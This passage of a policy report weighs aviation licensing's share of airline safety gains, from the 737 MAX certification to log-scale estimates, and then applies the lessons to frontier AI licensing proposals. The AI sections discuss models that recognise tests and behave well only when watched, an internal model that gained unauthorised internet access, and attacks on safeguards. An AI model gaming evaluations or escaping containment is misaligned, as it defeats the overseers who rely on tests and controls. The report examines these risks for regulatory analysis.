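| 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | Boeing mentions MCAS at meetings without emphasising it |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS | Hours later, officials unaware of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
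| 2016 | A delegate raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate does not tell the FAA |

The FAA's test pilots knew about the expanded MCAS by the summer of 2016. Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance. Boeing's written description was scattered across several documents, and its hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design.

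JATR believes that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Its members knew about the crashes, so hindsight may have influenced this judgment. But a Boeing delegate asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, so a well-informed reviewer could have found the flaw before the aircraft entered service.

### Commercial pressure on reviewers

Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and senior managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

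Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. JATR also saw signs of undue pressure on delegates. The inspector general cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for quick approval without allowing enough time for review, and found that the FAA's own engineers worked in a culture driven by certification schedules.

A later deadline might not have exposed the problem with MCAS. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for MAX pilots, which gave it a reason to present MCAS as a minor change whatever the schedule.

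### Two crashes and the grounding

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention cutting the power. On 29 October 2018, the next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so a lack of flying experience probably doesn't explain the crash.

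The sensor had also come from a certified repair company. The FAA revoked the company's certificate a year later, after finding that it had failed for almost ten years to complete and keep required records.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered instructions for responding to this kind of failure added to the flight manual, but it let the MAX keep flying. It began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019. Its managers were still reviewing the resulting report when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people. Another sensor had failed, and MCAS had activated four times in about six minutes.

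The FAA had certified the MAX and overseen its manufacturer, but it grounded the aircraft only on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. This is an argument for giving more than one regulator the power to ground an aircraft.

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. The MAX had crashed twice in its first 22 months of service. At that rate, it would have had another 1.8 crashes and about 315 deaths in the next 20 months, which is a rough estimate of what the grounding prevented. Because the estimate is based on only two crashes, its 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.2 to 6.6 crashes.

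This estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed. Without a grounding, the growing fleet would have added to the danger. But crews had learned about MCAS, Boeing would probably have fixed the software anyway, and some airlines and passengers would have avoided the aircraft. The grounding probably saved lives, though perhaps far fewer than 315.

It is less clear whether licensing deserves the credit. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time in the more than four months between the crashes, but did not. A government could also have the power to ground planes without approving their designs in advance, much as it can order recalls of unsafe cars.

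### Designs that certification changed

The FAA kept the MAX grounded until Boeing had corrected it. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser among the safety issues to resolve. Boeing redesigned MCAS to stop it activating repeatedly, and made extensive changes to the flight-control computer. New safety issues also emerged during the grounding. Reviewers knew where to look after two crashes, but some of the improvement probably came from a more thorough review.

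A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that even during this review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

MCAS is a documented example of certification changing a design before approval, and the change introduced a deadly flaw. JATR's members tried tight high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS switched off and noted no unsafe conditions. The original high-speed version may therefore have protected against a fairly small danger, while the later versions created a much larger one. JATR left open whether the MAX would be unsafe near a stall without such systems, so the requirement behind the low-speed version may have been justified even though Boeing's solution was not.

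Successful corrections are harder to find, because a bad design that engineers abandon early causes no crashes and often leaves no public document. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, who previously led the NTSB, credits certification with a "major role" in the safety record of airliners. His judgement is informed, but he does not estimate how many accidents certification prevented.

The MAX shows that an experienced regulator can approve a fatally flawed design without breaking its own procedures. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But one case can't show what share of design faults certification catches. Investigators studied the MAX because it failed, and there is no comparable public inquiry into each design that certification made safer.

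### Oversight of Boeing since 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. It requires the FAA to strengthen its oversight. The inspector general made 14 further recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Two were still open in June 2026, more than five years after the law passed. One of these was to update the changed product rule, under which the FAA had approved the MAX.

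The FAA has returned some authority to Boeing. After the second crash it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks making the final checks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates in July 2026 because both sides had reached similar findings. The FAA says its inspectors can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

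The alternating weeks were a sensible test, but an easy one for Boeing to pass. Its staff knew the FAA was comparing their results with the agency's own, and they may behave differently once the comparison ends. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same defects.

Final checks show whether an aircraft matches its approved design, so they would not have exposed the flaw in MCAS. But the approved design also included an alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, and final checks could have found that it did not work on most MAX aircraft leaving the factory. At least one delegate knew this in 2017 and 2018 and did not tell the FAA.

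Boeing's manufacturing has remained a concern. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month, a limit it had raised to 47 by the summer of 2026. Boeing has also paid a $3.1 million penalty for 737 production and safety violations (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*).

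Later that month the inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

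## Estimating licensing's share of the safety gain

If licensing means only the requirement to get permission, it probably accounts for 3 to 15 percent of the fall in airline death risk since the 1970s. If it also includes equipment mandates and enforcement, the share is probably 10 to 35 percent. Published estimates of this share are hard to find, so both ranges are this report's own calculations from the studies described so far. They depend partly on judgement, and weighing the same studies differently could reasonably give other figures.

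### Why the calculation uses logarithms

Worldwide death risk per boarding fell about 39-fold between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022, according to MIT News. Most safety measures act on whatever risk the others leave. If one measure halves the risk and another cuts it to a third, the two together leave a sixth. The total fall is therefore a product:

39 = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Each f is the factor by which one cause reduced the risk. Ordinary percentages work badly here. A measure that halved the risk would get credit for 51 percent of the fall if it came first, when there was a lot of risk to remove, and for less than 3 percent if it came last. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which removes this problem:

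share of a cause = ln f / ln 39

A measure that halved the risk then accounts for ln 2 / ln 39, or 19 percent, whenever it took effect. (A 39-fold fall is a little more than five halvings.)

A few crashes can change the death risk measured for recent years, but this has little effect on the result. In 2018–2022 a single crash in China caused 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in the two safest groups of countries. IATA (2026) reports that its own measure, fatality risk, rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. But if the death risk in 2018–2022 had been twice as high, a halving would account for 23 percent of the fall instead of 19.

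### What the measured differences would imply

The same formula converts the differences found in earlier studies into shares:

| Comparison | Risk ratio | Share of the fall, if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur-built and factory-built aircraft, fatal accidents | 3.4 | 33% |
| Sport pilots and private pilots, adjusted for age | 1.8 | 16% |
| BasicMed and third-class medical certificates, fatal accidents | 1.14 | 4% |
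| Airlines without and with an IATA audit, all accidents | 2.6 | 26% |
| Least safe and safest groups of countries | 36.5 | 98% |

These shares add up to 177 percent, so they can't all be right. Some change a lot with the choice of measure. The ratio of 3.4 for amateur-built aircraft is the NTSB's figure per flight hour for 2010. Over the decade the ratio averaged about 4, which would give a share of 38 percent. Counting fatal accidents per aircraft in 2010 gives a ratio of 2.5 and a share of 25 percent.

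The BasicMed share is also less precise than it looks. After Mills and Greenhaw adjusted for age and other differences, the ratio dropped to 1.05, which would account for about 1 percent of the safety gain. The confidence interval for that share runs from −9 to +12 percent.

A more basic problem is that licensing already existed in 1968. Comparing approved aircraft with unapproved ones measures the value of having approvals at all, but approvals were in place throughout. Licensing can therefore have contributed to the fall since 1968 only if its rules became stricter, covered more operators or were better enforced.

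Three of the five ratios also come from private flying. The amateur-built comparison doesn't show whether design approval matters more or less for airliners. It might matter less because their manufacturers have large engineering departments and a lot to lose from a crash, or more because airliners are much more complex and passengers can't judge their safety.

The ratio between countries comes from airline data, but it also reflects differences in wealth, airports and terrain. At most, it gives an upper limit of 98 percent on what better enforcement could achieve, which is too high to narrow the estimate much.

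### When causes depend on each other

Even if technology explains most of the gain, licensing may also explain a large share, because the two shares can overlap. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a debate in medicine where critics overlooked this kind of overlap. In the 1970s, American government scientists proposed that exposures at work caused up to 40 percent of cancers. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for too many cases for that to be possible. Their reasoning was wrong because one case can have several causes, and preventing any of them would have prevented the case.

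Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented cancer rates: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, smoking is responsible for 75 percent of cases and drinking for 67 percent, or 142 percent in total. Dividing responsibility in proportion to the logarithms of 4 and 3 gives smoking 56 percent and drinking 44 percent. These shares total 100 percent because the two effects multiply exactly (4 × 3 = 12).

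Effects don't always multiply this way. Pearce (2022) gives an example in which asbestos alone raises the risk of lung cancer fivefold, smoking alone raises it tenfold, and both together raise it 35-fold rather than 50-fold. Smoking's share of the combined effect, measured in logarithms, is then 65 percent if it is counted first and 55 percent if it is counted second.

The difference can be much larger in aviation, because some measures do little without others. Suppose that a terrain warning device prevents few crashes unless crews have trained to respond to it, and that the training does little without the device. These figures are invented:

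| | No compulsory training | Compulsory training |
|---|---|---|
| No warning device | 100 | 80 |
| Warning device | 80 | 40 |

The two measures together cut the risk from 100 to 40. If training came first, it cut the risk from 100 to 80 and gets 24 percent of the credit. If it came second, it cut the risk from 80 to 40 and gets 76 percent. The table doesn't show which order is correct.

The usual remedy is to average each cause's contribution over every possible order. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the resulting shares always add up to the whole and don't depend on the order of the causes. In the example, training and the device each get 50 percent.

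Averaging is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a government changed one measure. If the training requirement disappeared and airlines stopped training, the risk would double, from 40 to 80. If a government required training before the device existed, the risk would fall by only a fifth. The ranges below use this averaging, so they are a poor guide to the effect of abolishing licensing.

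### The narrow estimate: permission requirements alone

The narrow estimate covers changes since 1968 in what people and companies must show to get a licence or certificate. It has three parts:

| Requirement | Factor by which changes cut risk | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot licences and medical certificates | 1.00–1.15 | 0–4% |
| Approval of designs and factories | 1.05–1.30 | 1–7% |
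| Operating certificates | 1.05–1.20 | 1–5% |

The figures for pilots are low because the direct tests found little effect. BasicMed made no detectable difference to accidents, and the FAA expected no identifiable reduction in accidents from the 1,500-hour requirement. The range allows for a modest effect because airline pilots differ from private ones.

The estimate for design approval starts from the earlier calculation that official approvals might prevent about 40 percent of the fatal accidents that factory-built private aircraft would otherwise have. Having approvals at all would then reduce fatal accidents by a factor of 1.7. The upper figure of 1.3 assumes that requirements added since 1968 account for half of this effect on a logarithmic scale. That share is a guess, but it seems generous because the basic system of type certificates was already forty years old by then.

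The evidence is weakest for operating certificates. Neither change to the US commuter rules gave a usable estimate, and commuter airlines carry a small share of the world's passengers. The range also allows for the effect of better compulsory training and maintenance at larger airlines, which no study has isolated.

The three shares add up to between 3 and 16 percent, or roughly 3 to 15. A best guess is about 8 percent, slightly below the middle of the range, because the most careful comparisons found the smallest effects.

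This range leaves out the original introduction of licensing, which may have done more than all the later changes. Based on the established companies' accident rate in 1922, licensing could have prevented at most 82 percent of accidents, a 5.6-fold reduction. Amateur-built aircraft give a lower figure, 40 percent, for a similar question. Neither figure is a proper estimate, since the first is an upper limit and the second comes from hobbyists' aircraft.

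### The broad estimate: adding mandates and enforcement

Equipment mandates probably cut risk by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, which accounts for 3 to 11 percent of the fall. This excludes safety equipment that airlines would have bought anyway, which counts as technology. In the earlier example of terrain warnings, the factor was 1.09 if 80 percent of flights would have carried the device without a rule, and 1.34 if only 20 percent would have. The upper estimate of 1.5 also allows for collision avoidance, wind-shear equipment and other compulsory devices.

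Enforcement is harder to estimate. Barnett and Wang found that airlines had equal risks on routes they shared, though the data could not rule out a fourfold effect from the home regulator. Spence found fewer deaths where compliance was better. But the estimate also depends on how much enforcement has improved since 1968, and ICAO's audit scores show only modest progress over the ten years to 2024. It seems reasonable to credit better enforcement with a factor of 1.05 to 1.6, or 1 to 13 percent of the fall. The upper end assumes that it achieved a third of a fourfold improvement on a logarithmic scale.

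Adding up the parts puts licensing's share of the safety gain between 7 and 40 percent. The parts are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges, so 10 to 35 percent is a more sensible summary, with a best guess of about 20. The range shouldn't be much narrower, because the estimates share a source of error. If airlines would have done most of what the rules required anyway, all the estimates are too high.

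The shares are easier to judge when converted to deaths. The next table shows what the risk would be today if licensing had stayed as it was in 1968–1977 and everything else had improved as it did. It uses IATA's average of 208 onboard deaths a year for 2016–2025.

| Share of the fall | Risk today without it | Boardings per passenger death | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 3% | 1.1 times | 12.3 million | about 20 |
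| Narrow, 15% | 1.7 times | 7.9 million | about 150 |
| Broad, 10% | 1.4 times | 9.5 million | about 90 |
| Broad, 35% | 3.6 times | 3.8 million | about 540 |

So even a small share of the fall can be a worthwhile benefit. At the best guess of 20 percent, stricter rules, mandates and enforcement together roughly halve today's risk and save about 220 lives a year. That is much less than the 39-fold gain in safety that licensing would have produced if it had caused the whole fall.

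### How licensing compares with other causes

The remaining causes are no easier to measure, and their ranges are rougher still:

| Cause | Main evidence | Strength | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirements | Private pilots and aircraft under different rules | Weak to moderate | 3–15% |
| Equipment mandates | Accident types before and after each device | Moderate | 3–11% |
| Enforcement | Comparisons between countries and on shared routes | Weak | 1–13% |
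| Aircraft technology adopted without a mandate | Accident rates by jet generation | Moderate | 30–50% |
| Airports, air traffic control and navigation | The same airlines on different routes | Moderate | 10–30% |
| Training and crew practice beyond the legal minimum | Accident causes | Weak | 5–15% |
| Investigation, reporting and voluntary programmes | US trend before and after CAST | Weak | 3–15% |
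| Market pressure and liability | Crash costs, profits and the 1994 law | Moderate | Not separate |

The midpoints add up to roughly 100 percent because overlapping effects are split evenly among the factors. Market pressure has no share of its own because it works through the factors in the other rows. For example, if an airline buys safer aircraft to protect its reputation, the safety gain is counted under aircraft.

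Technology has the largest range because of Airbus's figures for jets flying in the same decade. Third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. The fourth generation made 59 percent of jet flights in 2025. If those flights had the third generation's accident rate, the risk across all jets would be about 1.7 times what it is, which is equivalent to 15 percent of the fall. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus's *Accident Rates*, so a few lucky years can't explain their record, though it might be partly because better airlines fly them.

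The earlier drop in accident rates, from the second generation of jets to the third, was eightfold, but the two rates come from different decades. Crediting the aircraft with half of that drop, again on a logarithmic scale, adds another 28 percent, for a total of 43 percent. That total includes some equipment that regulators required, and it depends on jet accident rates being a fair guide to the risk of death on all airlines.

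The range for airports and air traffic control relies mostly on the eightfold difference that Barnett and Wang found between routes flown by the same rich countries' airlines. That difference is between places, and only the part that improved over time can count towards the safety gain. Recent accidents suggest that airports still matter. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones.

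The upper limit for investigation and reporting comes from the United States, where risk fell to a third to a half below the old trend after CAST began. That would be 11 to 19 percent of a 39-fold fall, though other causes contributed. Other countries may also have learned less from their own accidents. IATA reports that only 63 percent of investigations into accidents in 2019–2023 produced reports that met international obligations, and 19 percent did in Africa.

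### The best case for a higher figure

Licensing may have kept careless newcomers from raising the risk as flying grew, an effect the statistics can't show. Jet flights worldwide rose from 8.3 million in 1975 to 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus, so this effect could be large even if the written rules hardly changed.

Licensing may also have made other measures work. A safety device saves few lives if crews ignore it, and an airline with an operating certificate has to train its crews. Investigators' recommendations spread faster when a regulator can ground an airline that refuses to follow them. Averaging over all the orders in which the measures could have been introduced gives licensing half the credit for such combinations, but someone who thinks the other measures would have failed without licensing could reasonably give it more.

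The direct tests are also weak enough to miss large effects. A reader who finds all this persuasive might put the broad share at 50 percent. Under the licensing of the 1970s, today's risk would then be about six times higher, or one death per 2.2 million boardings. That is worse than the world average for 1998–2007, so the other improvements of five decades would together have left flying less safe than it was twenty years ago. This seems too pessimistic about those improvements, though the data can't exclude it.

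### The best case for a lower figure

Rules often require what good airlines already do, as with regional airlines' hiring minimums and airlines' early purchases of enhanced terrain warning systems. If this is typical, a new rule changes the behaviour of only a few operators, and comparing safety before and after the rule overstates licensing's effect by including changes that were already under way.

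The accident record fits this view, since no change in its trend clearly follows from a licensing law. Regulators also certified the 737 MAX, and the cost of approvals may have kept some useful equipment out of older aircraft. On this view, the narrow share could be close to zero or even slightly negative, and the broad share could be about 5 percent, nearly all of it from mandates.

The case for a lower figure is stronger for licence requirements than for mandates and enforcement. Researchers comparing similar groups have usually found that licence requirements had little effect, while the case for mandates and enforcement rests mainly on the good safety record of terrain warnings. Better evidence would therefore be more likely to lower the narrow estimate than the broad one.

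## AI licensing proposals and how AI differs from aircraft

AI licensing would require a company to get official permission before it trains, uses or releases certain AI models. Proposals usually cover only "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The American state laws on frontier models and the European Union's AI Act make developers assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents, but do not require such permission.

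### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. The idea then lost support. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred releases posing certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law mainly requires disclosure.

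Interest in licensing revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered a government review before release. The order it issued in June made that review voluntary.

| Proposal or law | Status | What it means for a release |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body modelled on FINRA | Proposal, July 2026 | Review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first, later compulsory |
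| Sunstein's AI commission | Proposal, September 2026 | Licensing left open |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished | Government could block a release |
| Cantwell's framework | Outline, October 2026 | No release until an independent audit confirms safety |
| California and New York laws | Signed in 2025 | Disclosure |
| Illinois law | Signed in July 2026 | Disclosure, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
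| EU AI Act | In force | Safety duties, but no permission |

Demis Hassabis proposed the standards body while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. FINRA is an industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan in July. If review became a condition of releasing a model in the United States, it would be a licence, though one partly controlled by the industry.

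The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more hesitant about licensing. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) says that a new agency should be able to write rules, demand reports, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. He says only that it "might" license, and that this is not clear.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release and let developers challenge that decision in court. This blocking power resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than a type certificate, because developers could release a model unless the government objected. Such a power helps only if the regulator uses it, and the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett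 and Gold, 2026).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, goes furthest. Her outline, which is not yet a bill, would have federal experts set the standards and independent auditors check each covered model against them before release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). This is close to licensing, except that an auditor rather than an official might give the final approval. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, written just before the November midterm elections, Lorica (2026) thought that proposals to regulate frontier developers could be taken more seriously if Democrats won at least one chamber of Congress and a few governorships.

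### What disclosure laws leave out

The three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Advocates of stricter rules answer that disclosure sets no minimum level of safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could comply with California's law by publishing a plan to do almost nothing, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new plan. Illinois added yearly outside audits. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

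Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law requires large developers to do what they already say they do. The same happened in aviation, where, for example, regional airlines already required more flight hours than the legal minimum. Such rules change the behaviour of only a few companies. A licence could require more than companies already do, but regulators might also base it on existing practice.

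The EU AI Act sets broader duties for the most powerful models, including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, some of which require a formal conformity assessment, are closer to aircraft certification. Vietnam requires assessments, audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But these rules depend on what a system is for, and a frontier model has no single purpose.

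### What the aviation evidence assumes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because the comparison can show that a policy that worked for one would fail for the other.

Aviation licensing had several advantages, most of which AI lacks. Aircraft designs stayed much the same after approval, and tests gave some idea of how an aircraft would behave in service. Regulators could learn from millions of similar flights. Approval came before passengers were at risk, almost everyone on board wanted the flight to go well, and it was easy to say which aircraft needed a licence. However, some of the differences between AI and aircraft make requiring permission early more valuable.

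### Models change faster than aircraft

The 737 MAX was a new version of a design from the 1960s. AI developers bring out new models far more often. Suppose that one developer released four in seven weeks, and that Hassabis's standards body took the full 30 days over each. The workload from that developer alone would be:

models under review = releases per day × days of review = (4 / 49) × 30 ≈ 2.4

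Reviewers would have two or three of one developer's models to test at any time, plus every other developer's. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that people who can do this work are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. The FAA was similarly outnumbered at Boeing, and it missed a flaw even though the aircraft took years to develop.

A model can also change after approval. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent when given tools, memory and permission to act repeatedly. A certificate describes the model only as it was when tested. The FAA's rule for changed aircraft dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes to the 737, and frequent model updates would raise that problem much more often.

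These differences weaken the case for approving models one by one. Cantwell proposes continuous testing against standards that the government regularly updates. Another option is to license the developer, much as an operating certificate licenses an airline, because a company's security and testing practices probably change more slowly than its models. Licensing developers seems the more promising form of AI licensing, but operating certificates have the weakest evidence of benefit of any part of aviation licensing.

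Fast change can also limit the harm from mistakes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it within hours, so approving it in advance matters less than for an aircraft. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies, so the case for checking these models before release is much stronger.

### Tests that a model can recognise

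An aircraft can't detect that it is being tested, but some AI models show signs of recognising when they are under evaluation. Pilots can also tell a test flight from a passenger flight, which is one reason why Boeing's assumption that they would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds was unrealistic.

A simple model shows how this could mislead a regulator. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test:

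misbehaviour seen in tests = m × (1 − p)

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 of the situations it takes to be real, but never in a test it recognises. If the next version recognises 90 percent of tests instead of 50 percent, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls by 80 percent, although it is no safer. Counts of airline safety reports can also fall when safety has not improved.

Reviewers would need about 3,000 test runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once if the model recognised none of the tests, and about 30,000 if it recognised 90 percent of them. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough.

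This difference probably weakens the case for prior permission more than any other, because a certificate is of little use if the tests behind it don't predict behaviour in use. It also undermines disclosure laws, under which companies publish results from the same kinds of test. But official approval could do extra harm if it led customers to trust a model that passed only because it recognised the tests.

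Advocates can reply that the developer should carry the burden of proof, so the regulator should refuse permission if a company can't show that its test results are trustworthy. Hassabis's plan includes tests for deceptive capabilities, and ARI (2026) and other groups ask the Senate in an open letter for independent evaluation of both the finished models and how companies develop them. But researchers have no agreed way to measure what frontier models can do, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. A regulator that insisted on proof might therefore have to refuse every advanced model. Some advocates would accept that result, but it would amount to a ban rather than a licensing system.

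### Harms with no accident record

Aviation regulators can learn from tens of millions of flights a year. The American state laws on AI are aimed at events far outside ordinary experience, those that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A standard rule of thumb shows how little a clean record reveals about such events:

highest plausible risk per release ≈ 3 / number of releases without a catastrophe

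After 100 safe releases, the true risk could still be as high as 3 percent for each new model, at the 95 percent confidence level. This assumes that the next model resembles the last hundred, which is doubtful when abilities are growing quickly. By contrast, the limit for a "hazardous" failure in an aircraft is one in 10 million flight hours, and Boeing misjudged even that risk despite half a century of experience with the 737.

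This is a poor basis for aviation-style rules. Aviation regulators required terrain warning devices after years of similar crashes, so they knew what to prevent and could later see whether the devices worked. An AI regulator would have to guess which accidents to guard against, and might never learn whether its licences had prevented any.

Advocates see the lack of precedent as the main reason to act early. Learning from crashes was tolerable in aviation because each one killed a few hundred people at most. ARI wrote in its letter that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which nobody would want to learn about by trial and error. Sunstein therefore begins with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rather than the FAA.

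*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma: writing rules too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. California's law is meant to collect evidence first. This works if small incidents come before large ones, as they have with cyberattacks. Models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It is less clear that similar warnings would precede a biological attack.

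AI's lack of a comparable accident record weakens any argument that licensing will work for AI because it worked for aircraft, but it strengthens the separate argument that some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. The weight of that second argument depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, which no one can estimate from aviation statistics.

### Models in use before release

Airlines can't carry passengers on a new aircraft design until the FAA approves it. AI developers, however, routinely use new models internally before releasing them, including to develop later models.

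AI models can be dangerous before they are released. Lorica reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent this incident.

Most of the proposals do little about how developers use AI internally before release. Hassabis's review, the Senate draft and Cantwell's audit would all take effect at release, although Cantwell also wants federal standards for development, including for agents that escape secure test environments. Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers to assess risks before any significant internal use and to send the state a summary about every three months. But the developers do the assessments themselves and can go ahead without waiting for the state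 to respond.

ARI's letter asks for examination before both internal and external deployment. If the worst risks arise inside the companies, the case for requiring a licence is stronger, but the licence would have to come earlier, before training or before a model starts work on its successor. Such a licence would interfere with daily research much more than a type certificate does.

It would also be hard to define. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, thinks it is practical in principle to evaluate internal models before they help build new ones, but he asks who would set the criteria. He also wonders whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because that may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

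### Users who want the safeguards to fail

Pilots and passengers nearly always want the aircraft to land safely. Attacks happen, but only a few people can attack an aircraft at a time, and the main defence is screening passengers rather than approving designs.

A widely used AI model may face hostile users all the time. If each attempt at misuse succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

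1 − (1 − s)^N

If attempts are independent, a safeguard that fails on average once in a million attempts has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a million attempts, and a 99 percent chance in five million. Real attempts are not independent, because people share methods that work. A failure rate that would be excellent for a mechanical part could be far too high for a safeguard that people are trying to defeat.

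Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can also remove its safeguards.

Misuse strengthens the case for testing safeguards before release, especially for open-weight models. But attackers keep looking for ways around safeguards after the test is over, which makes a single approval less reliable. Misuse also draws attention to who needs a licence. Aviation licenses the manufacturer, the airline, the pilot and the mechanic, while the American state AI laws place nearly all their duties on the developer. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

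Licensing can't stop someone from misusing a model built in a country without such rules. To address this, Cantwell proposes special standards for open models and American leadership of international cooperation, neither of which exists yet in that form. The licensing body could also add to the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that an organisation with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The FAA holds trade secrets, but nothing of comparable value to spies.

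### Deciding which models need a licence

The nine-seat threshold separating American airlines from smaller scheduled operators is arbitrary, but seats are easy to count, and an airline can't carry the same number of passengers with fewer seats.

AI laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶ operations and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk."

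The American compute threshold may already miss some of the most capable models. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025. The count did not include Mythos, the model that led the White House to consider reviews before release, but outsiders can only estimate how much compute a developer used. Read literally, Illinois's requirement to publish a report before deploying a new "frontier model" would not apply to any model below the threshold, however capable.

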